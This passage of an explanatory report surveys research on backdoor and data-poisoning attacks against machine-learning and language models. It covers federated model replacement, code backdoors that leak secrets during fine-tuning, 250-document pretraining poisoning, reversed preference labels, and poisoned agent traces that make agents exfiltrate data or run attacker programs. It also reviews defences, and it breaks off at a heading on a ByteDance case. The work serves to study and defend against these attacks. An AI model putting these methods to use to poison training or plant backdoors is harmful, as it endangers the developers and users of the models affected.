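$$L_{\text{attacker}}=\alpha\,L_{\text{class}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ano}}.$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on both ordinary and backdoor examples, and $L_{\text{ano}}$ grows as the attacker's model differs more from what the server would consider normal. The combined loss has the same form as the blind attack's weighted sum, but a fixed $\alpha$ is much less of a problem here because the attacker has the current model, can test the result before sending it, and can try another value. Added loss terms have defeated some backdoor detectors, both in this setting and in the blind attack.

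A suitable loss isn't enough by itself, because averaging dilutes the attacker's contribution. If $\theta$ are the shared parameters and $\theta_i$ those returned by participant $i$, the server computes

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\eta_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\theta_i-\theta),$$

where $n$ is the total number of participants, $m$ the number chosen in this round and $\eta_s$ the server's learning rate. With $n=100$ and $\eta_s=1$, each participant's change counts for only a hundredth. The attacker therefore multiplies the malicious change by 100 before sending it. Late in training, the honest changes roughly cancel out, so the attacker's model largely replaces the shared one.

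Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. They tried to make the model classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, as birds. After a single malicious update, the attack success rate rose to almost 100%, while accuracy on the ordinary task stayed the same. The success rate then gradually declined as honest participants continued training. In the word predictor, backdoors for common sentences or with rare last words faded fastest, but even one of these worked for more than 20 rounds.

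Poisoning the participants' data alone was much less effective. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants did as well as a data poisoner who controlled 20%. In word prediction, with about 80,000 participants, eight malicious ones were enough for an average success rate of 50%. According to the paper's introduction, data poisoning would need 400 participants for this, but the results section gives 2.5%, which would be about 2,000. The altered loss can't be the only reason for this advantage, because the attacker also multiplied the changes and the data poisoner didn't.

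The federated attacker can see the model and tune the loss, but honest participants overwrite the backdoor. The blind attacker can't tune anything, but the altered code runs inside the main training process and can affect as many batches as the attacker wants.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues with introducing backdoors to federated learning. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes later attacks designed to keep the backdoor working after the attacker stops taking part.

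An attacker who has the finished model doesn't need a loss function to plant a backdoor. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the parameters of trained networks directly. Their backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by about three percentage points at most. They class the blind attack as code poisoning, which leaves the training process to create the backdoor. Their own method works after training and requires access to the finished model, which a blind attacker lacks.

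### Altered code in language-model fine-tuning

Attackers can change what a language model learns to aim for by corrupting the preferences or rewards used in its training, or through code. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers the case of an organisation that downloads a public language model, fine-tunes it on private data on its own computers, and offers the result as an online service. Public models often come with their own code that users have to run, as did nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

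The altered code is in the software that defines the model rather than in a separate loss library, but it works on a similar principle to the blind attack. During fine-tuning, the code adds a second training goal that the owner didn't choose. This makes the model memorise secrets in the private data, such as passwords for online services, and reveal them in response to particular queries. The attacker has no access to the data or the training computers, and can only send text to the finished service and read its answers.

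Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in three datasets and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, on them. The attacker recovered more than 98% of the secrets exactly. Scores on the ordinary tasks were within about 3% of those from clean fine-tuning. An earlier attack that altered the model's parameters before release, but not its code, recovered none. The new attack also worked on three larger models, where changes in scores on the ordinary tasks ranged from a 6.0% loss to a 1.8% gain.

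The recovery rate depends on how many secrets the data contains. In the main tests, secrets made up about 0.37% of the text, the natural share in a collection of real company emails. At 0.68%, the recovery rate fell to 66.92% for the small model and 84.79% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The attacker must also decide in advance which kinds of secret the code should look for.

The extra computation would be harder to notice than in the original blind attack. It lengthened training by 13.8% and raised memory use by 0.55%, which a developer with no earlier run to compare could easily miss. Differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the model, stopped the attack completely but also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues warn that malicious model code could switch this protection off.

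## How much poisoned text does it take to affect a language model's pretraining?

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents, mostly web pages, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. That next token is the label for the text before it, so anyone who gets a page into the collection controls both the inputs and the labels on that page. Developers then turn the pretrained model, or base model, into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

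Researchers used to assume that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the pretraining data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set that share at 0.1%. Under Chinchilla scaling, a common rule of thumb, developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. A 0.1% share of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If an attacker did need a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data.

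### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each of the eight set-ups received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. Three runs per combination gave 72 models.

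Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a short trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers chose gibberish because they could test for it during pretraining. They couldn't have tested a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests at that stage, because a base model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

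They measured gibberish by its perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big).$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the $t$-th of the $T$ tokens it wrote. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing each token from 20 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the two perplexities. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

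With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The true threshold is probably below 250 poisoned documents, since the researchers tested only three quantities. Curves published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the research, show that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models started to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smallest model was the hardest to poison. It needed about 150 to 250, and with 250 its final increase in perplexity was only about half that of the larger models. The number needed is therefore nearly constant, as the paper's title states.

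In the main comparison, model size and dataset size grew together, and because larger models learn more from each example, this might have cancelled out the dilution by clean text. The runs with half and double the data help separate these effects. For models of the same size, the gibberish appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents even when the amount of clean text varied fourfold.

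Dilution probably does so little because the trigger sets poisoned inputs apart from clean ones, which is also why BadNets barely affected clean accuracy. Clean web pages almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model almost no evidence about what should follow it. They can weaken the backdoor mainly indirectly, by changing parameters that it relies on.

### From English to German

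Souly and colleagues also tested a less crude backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions, from about halfway. Each poisoned example contained the trigger followed by 300 tokens of German translation. Attack success rates were similar in runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, even though the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

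The attack required more poisoned examples in total when they made up a larger share of each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that training must include a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned examples produce a hundred such updates if each is in a separate batch, but only one if they are all in the same batch.

This is only a hypothesis, and the simplest version of gradient descent doesn't explain it. Because a batch averages its gradients, a hundred poisoned examples would move the parameters about equally far whether they shared a batch or were spread over many, if the steps were small. The difference may come from the optimiser, which rescales large gradients. When batches contained only poison, the backdoor needed about four batches of 1,024 examples, whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. A real attacker's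 documents would rarely share a batch, so the researchers expect the density of poison within batches to matter little in practice.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which made the backdoor last longest. In a separate run that added the poison near the end of pretraining, each tenfold increase in the number of clean steps lowered the attack's success rate by about the same amount. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped.

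Training against the behaviour itself worked much better. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the success rate dropped almost to zero. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests in general, but they would have no reason to train against an obscure behaviour they don't know about.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found this, and *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same result from 161 runs, with a backdoor that needed about 750 to 1,000 poisoned examples.

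### Getting text into the dataset

Souly and colleagues put the poison into the training data themselves. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would get that far:

$$P(\text{included})=\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps them}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}}\approx 0.0013.$$

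The first number comes from about 182,000 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in open pretraining datasets. For the other two, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites. They replaced real comments in saved pages with their own text and ran the pages through the filters of the open dataset Dolma 3. At these odds, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try to post on about 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

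The figure of 250 in that calculation comes from a quite different kind of document. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them ordinary text or gibberish that would be hard to post as a comment. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. The estimate may also be too high because some sites block automated posts in ways that can't be detected from a saved page.

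### A change of preference

Graf and colleagues then tested whether comments of this kind would affect a model. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. On new questions, they measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped.

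Models trained on clean data preferred the attacker's choice 51% to 57% of the time. The table gives the increase in percentage points for each share of poisoned text, before and after instruction tuning (post-training on example conversations). The tuning data contained no poison.

| Parameters | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
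| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The experiment varied the share of poison in the training data, but the results before tuning fit the number of poisoned tokens fairly well. A 0.01% share is about 260,000 tokens for the smallest model, and a 0.001% share is about 284,000 for the 709-million-parameter model. These amounts produced similar increases of 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison in each, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The match isn't always as close. About 600,000 poisoned tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 11.2.

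Instruction tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. At a 0.1% share of poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the increase and the two largest kept less than 15%, though the largest kept about a fifth at the lower shares. The remaining increases are small for a test with 20 held-out questions per pair of rivals, so a difference of a point or two may be chance. When the researchers removed the question-and-answer labels from the poison, which makes it harder to filter out, the largest model showed no increase after tuning.

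### A backdoor that survives post-training

The newest experiment, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite about model size. It pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned each into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request without the attacker's help.

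All three sizes trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. After three stages of post-training on clean data, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare string, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Every model saw the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the increase must come from model size.

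These rates count a request as a success if the agent ran the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of only about 8% would produce a rate of 92.7%. This measure suits an attacker who needs one success among many users, but it isn't comparable with the attack success rates earlier in the report.

The result depended heavily on how the poison was written. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, produced the 92.7%, while imitation conversations in which an assistant ran the command produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues think post-training overwrites a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned "fact".

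They also lowered the amount of poison, using the rare string and the largest model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of requests. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the total in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the behaviour they want to cause, even if it doesn't depend much on the size of the dataset. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so neither figure is precise.

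### How general quality declines

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied what poison does to a model's ability to predict clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the tokens, they found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately follows a power law:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\ \approx\ C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

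Halving the poison halves the damage if the exponent $a$ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if $a$ is 2. The researchers trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using gibberish or a switch to French as the poison. The fitted $a$ wasn't a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training.

A fractional exponent is surprising because smooth models give $a=2$. Suppose a model with one parameter has a loss of $(\theta-1)^2$ on clean text and $(\theta+1)^2$ on poison. Training on the mixture minimises

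$$(1-\varepsilon)(\theta-1)^2+\varepsilon(\theta+1)^2,$$

which gives $\theta=1-2\varepsilon$ and a clean loss of $4\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the losses are smooth and the clean loss has a well-defined minimum. Poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage grows only with $\varepsilon^2$.

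They get a fractional exponent by combining two ingredients. Rare, extreme examples contain much of the useful information, and the learner limits how much any example can count. Call the limit $\tau$. A low limit discards useful information, causing an error proportional to $\tau^{-\beta}$. A high one gives poison more influence, causing an error proportional to $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. The two errors balance when $\tau$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Each is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and because the damage grows with the square of the error,

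$$a=\frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}.$$

For a version of linear regression, they solved the problem exactly. If the chance that an example's size exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, the best choice of limit gives

$$a=\frac{q}{q+2}\ \text{ with few examples per parameter,}\qquad a=2-\frac{2}{q}\ \text{ with very many.}$$

For $q=2$, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth in the first case and a hundredth in the second. When examples are scarce, a poisoned one can dominate the few parameters it affects, because little clean data offsets it. When they are plentiful, every parameter is trained on a little poison and a lot of clean data. Simulations of the regression matched both formulas for $q$ between 1.5 and 4.

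The link to language models is weaker. Halder and colleagues argue that training time is the limit because longer training lets the model learn from directions in which the loss is almost flat. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters support the assumption that there are many such directions. But they also have to assume that training stops near the point where the two errors balance, which they can't control. The theory shows how a fractional exponent could arise but doesn't yet predict the exponent for a new model.

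These results are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, because a backdoor can work perfectly while predictions on clean text hardly change. If $a$ were 1, reducing the poison from 1% of the data to 0.00016% would make the general damage 6,250 times smaller, yet 0.00016% was enough to plant a backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model. The share of poisoned text is therefore the more useful measure for attacks meant to make a model worse at everything, and the number of poisoned documents is more useful for backdoors. Halder and colleagues warn that their power law may not extend to very small shares.

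### Beyond the sizes tested

None of these experiments used a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). If 250 documents were still enough for a model trained on 26 trillion tokens, a hundred times the largest dataset tested, they would make up 0.0000016% of its data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours.

The effect of model size after post-training is especially uncertain, because larger models kept less of the planted preference in one study and more of the backdoor in another. Clean post-training may affect the two behaviours differently. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about cars and aeroplanes, but its examples rarely include a backdoor's trigger, so they rarely train the model to ignore it. The studies also used different post-training methods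 and mostly different model sizes, so it is not yet known which trend would continue in a frontier model.

Anthropic also argues that the number of documents is not an attacker's main difficulty. Someone who could guarantee that one page entered the dataset could make that page longer. Getting past the filters is harder, but filters have to be extremely thorough if a fixed number of documents is enough for an attack. A filter that removed 99% of the poisoned documents would force an attacker to publish 25,000 instead of 250, however much clean text the developer added.

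## Can poisoned fine-tuning data or feedback corrupt a language model?

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, sometimes only a few thousand examples. The data comes from contractors, public repositories, other AI models and sometimes the assistant's own users.

Developers usually combine three fine-tuning methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but developers often compute it only on the response. In preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to write more like the preferred one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward can come from a second model trained on human comparisons or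 from an automatic check, such as a test of whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

### Teaching an assistant to stop refusing

Souly and colleagues, who used 250 poisoned documents to make models write gibberish, also tested backdoors in supervised fine-tuning. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that already works as an assistant, and tried to make it comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

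Their fine-tuning data combined ordinary instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired a harmful request containing the trigger with a harmful answer. The model trained on this data once. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

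Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests, even if they contained a similar phrase. It also did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without poison.

The design helped keep the backdoor hidden, because every dataset contained equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples. The refusals trained the model to comply only when the trigger was present. A real attacker would also have to supply refusals, or rely on the developer's own safety data. Souly and colleagues also note that researchers know less about how an attacker would gain access to fine-tuning data than about how one could poison web pages. They mention the possibility of infiltrating the contractors who write the fine-tuning data.

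### Ten examples in a thousand

Some attacks need no trigger because the task itself sets off the behaviour. Sun, Suri and colleagues (*PoisonForge*, 2026) tried to make models mention a chosen year, animal, place or name whenever they wrote a poem or story. An attacker could use the same method to promote a product or a country.

They fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The table shows how often the poems contained the attacker's choice, both on average across 16 versions of the attack and for the most successful version. "Spillover" is how often that choice appeared in unrelated tasks. Each model's name ends with its size in billions of parameters.

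| Model | Average success (%) | Best version (%) | Spillover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.4 | 72.9 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.6 | 81.5 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2-3B | 30.1 | 73.7 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 33.7 | 84.9 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9 | 57.1 | 1.33 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1 | 80.7 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8 | 86.3 | 1.38 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5 | 91.5 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.8 | 70.8 | 0.25 |
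| Yi-1.5-9B | 32.7 | 77.5 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2-14B | 52.2 | 90.5 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-2-32B | 47.6 | 91.0 | 0.18 |

The average success rate across all models was 38.8%, and the average spillover was 0.47%. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by only about one percentage point on average, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would have missed the attack.

Sun and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's size and its vulnerability. The two largest models had the highest average attack success rates, but both belong to the same family, and models with 2 to 4 billion parameters averaged almost the same as those with 7 to 9 billion (36% and 37%). The design of the poison mattered more. Mentioning the chosen word five times in each poisoned example, instead of once, roughly doubled the success rate.

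The 1% share makes the attack look more efficient than it was. The clean examples all came from other tasks, so only the ten poisoned examples showed the models how to do the targeted task, and the models trained on them for six epochs. If the dataset had included unpoisoned poems, they would have directly contradicted the poisoned examples, and the attacker would probably have needed more of those.

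### How false comparisons change the goal

In supervised fine-tuning, a poisoned example shows the model a bad response to imitate. In preference training, a false comparison can change what the model later tries to achieve. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) sets out the standard method, which begins by training a reward model $r$ to score responses. For a prompt $x$ with two responses $a$ and $b$, the reward model predicts the probability that a person prefers $a$:

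$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\sigma(d),\qquad d=r(x,a)-r(x,b),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

If the person chose $a$, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(d)$, and training increases $d$. If an attacker reverses the recorded choice, the loss becomes $-\ln\sigma(-d)$, and training decreases $d$.

Suppose everyone honestly prefers $a$, but an attacker reverses a share $f$ of the comparisons. The average loss is

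$$-(1-f)\ln\sigma(d)-f\ln\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest when $d=\ln\frac{1-f}{f}$. With 10% of the comparisons reversed, $d$ is about 2.2, so the reward model still prefers $a$. At 50% it has no preference, and at 90% $d$ is about $-2.2$, so it prefers $b$.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model $\pi$ to get high rewards without moving too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A number $\tau$ sets how strongly training holds it back. The best solution satisfies

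$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\;e^{d/\tau}.$$

If both responses were equally likely at first and $\tau=1$, the model ends up nine times as likely to write $a$ as $b$ when 10% of the comparisons are false, and nine times as likely to write $b$ as $a$ when 90% are. With $\tau=0.5$, both ratios rise to 81. The reinforcement learning code works correctly in every case, but it maximizes a reward learned from the false comparisons. An attacker can therefore change the training objective by altering only the data.

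An attacker can plant a backdoor without reversing 90% of all comparisons, which would be unrealistic. If the attacker adds a trigger to the poisoned prompts, nearly all the comparisons that contain the trigger are reversed, even if they are a tiny share of the dataset. The reward model can then learn to score $b$ higher when the trigger is present and $a$ higher otherwise.

Many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss but replaces $r(x,a)$ with $\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}$, where $\beta$ is a constant, so each comparison changes the language model directly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) points out that standard DPO does not account for the possibility that someone reversed a recorded preference.

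Reversing one comparison adds $\nabla_\theta d$ to the gradient, because the derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-1$ for the honest comparison and $\sigma(d)$ for the reversed one, a difference that is always 1. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that this addition stays the same throughout training in log-linear models, which score each response with a weighted sum of fixed features. An attacker could then calculate in advance how any set of reversals would shift the gradient. In a real language model, the shift depends on the current parameters, so the calculation is only approximate, much as in gradient matching.

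### From poisoned comparisons to a user's upvotes

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human comparisons used to train a reward model. The language model trained with that reward model obeyed harmful requests when the prompt contained a chosen word. Later attacks used less poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a harmful backdoor through direct preference optimization (DPO). It also cites an attack that reversed 0.3% of the labels.

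Theory suggests that some preference attacks are harder. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a 2025 proof shows that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them to mislead preference training. The two findings may be compatible, because few honest comparisons counteract a backdoor, while an attacker who wants to change the model's ordinary behaviour has to outweigh many.

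These attackers could write or alter the training data. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who, as an ordinary user, can only prompt the model and upvote or downvote its responses. The attacker can't upvote a response the model never gives, and upvoting one it always gives teaches it almost nothing. The attacker therefore prompts the model to give a true and a false answer about equally often, and upvotes the false one.

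The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, an open model, using 200 poisoned ratings in a set of 2,000. The training method, KTO, makes upvoted responses more likely and downvoted ones less likely. When the model had to choose between two statements about an invented animal, it chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. Diluting the poisoned ratings with clean ones didn't help much. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison.

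The effect on false facts mostly disappeared when the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two choices. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of answers contained the false claim. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach. With the original 200 poisoned ratings, 60% of the model's programs for open-ended tasks contained the attacker's security flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than replacing its knowledge.

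When they repeated the invented-animal test with DPO, the false claim appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones, though they call the results "comparable to KTO". The attack therefore seems to depend a lot on the training method. It is also unclear how well it would work on a commercial assistant, since the developer may filter the ratings or not train on them at all.

### Rewards from an automatic check

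An attacker can still corrupt training that uses an automatic check instead of human comparisons, by choosing which problems the model trains on. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned examples to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in maths, science or programming. In each poisoned example, the model tended to earn the reward only if it also answered a harmful request. The checker worked as intended, but it covered only the solution to the ordinary problem, so training rewarded the harmful text too.

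Averaged over five models and three kinds of problem, the poisoned models gave harmful answers to 69% of requests with the trigger, compared with 15% for models trained on clean data alone. Without the trigger, their safety scores differed from those of the clean models by at most 0.6 percentage points. The paper describes the increase as 73%, but the rise from 15% to 69% is about 54 percentage points.

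### Agents that learn from recorded work

Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of a task. Many traces come from a stronger agent, called the teacher. A poisoned trace can show an agent how to take a harmful action as well as what to write.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent send a user's private information to an outside server. They used τ-Bench, where agents use software tools to handle retail and airline requests, and WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. In the simplest attack, they added poisoned traces to the training data. On τ-Bench, with about 4,000 clean traces, 40 poisoned ones had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of 1.02%, but 100 gave 97.13%. On WebArena, with 45,000 clean examples, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225,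 and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. Because the thresholds are so sharp, a test with slightly too few poisoned examples could make a dangerous attack look harmless.

An attacker who can't reach the training data may still be able to control a website or tool that the teacher model uses. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions there, which made the teacher take a malicious action while it recorded training traces. A smaller agent trained on those traces took the same action when it encountered the hidden text, in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and 91.65% of WebArena tasks. Hidden instructions also misled agents without poisoned training, but only 17% and 41% of the time, respectively.

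The poisoned training made the agents better at their ordinary work. On τ-Bench, the share of tasks completed rose from 22.61% to 43.77%, about the same gain as clean traces gave, because the poisoned traces also showed the agent how to finish the task. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on larger models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

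The type of trigger made a large difference. When 5% of the WebArena examples contained poison, a 100-token trigger in natural language worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking one. A natural trigger can also be broader than one fixed string. The file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining worked even on paths that weren't in the poisoned documents.

Boisvert and colleagues poisoned their own models and tested them on benchmarks, so their results show that the attack is possible but not that anyone has used it. Security companies are now studying the same problem in programming tools. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from November, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's program. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper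 agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), published two days earlier, covers an attack that directly edits fewer than ten of a model's neurons instead of poisoning its training data.

### What later clean training removes

A developer who downloads a poisoned model will usually train it further on clean data, which rarely contains the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples. The backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena, even though the clean WebArena data came from the same source as the poisoned data. However, these backdoors were unusually strong because poisoned examples made up half of the original training data on τ-Bench and a quarter on WebArena.

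Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues took a τ-Bench agent trained on 5% poisoned data and trained it further with three passes over 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each task it completed. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks. Even if it had, an agent that leaked data could still have earned the reward by completing the task.

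Safety training can also fail to remove backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites experiments by Anthropic in which a range of methods failed to do so. One of these, adversarial training, may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

Training on clean data weakens some backdoors, including many in image classifiers and the one Souly and colleagues planted to make a model switch to German. Poison without a trigger, as in *PoisonForge*, should also be easier to remove, because any clean example of the targeted task contradicts it.

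Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a more active approach for developers who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger. The developer plants a second, known backdoor, then trains the model to ignore it, in the hope that this also removes the first. In 115 experiments on agents built from one 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases the first survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action instead.

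Training the model to ignore the second backdoor removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. Afterwards, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The method was less effective on models with several hidden backdoors, where planting a new one erased only about 36% of the existing ones. One model's internal activity still showed traces of the original trigger even after the harmful action had stopped.

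## Has anyone corrupted AI training outside the laboratory?

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers poisoned their own models. To show that someone has poisoned a real developer's model, an investigator would need to find the altered data or code and show that it changed the model. The case with the most public detail is a dispute at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

### The ByteDance intern

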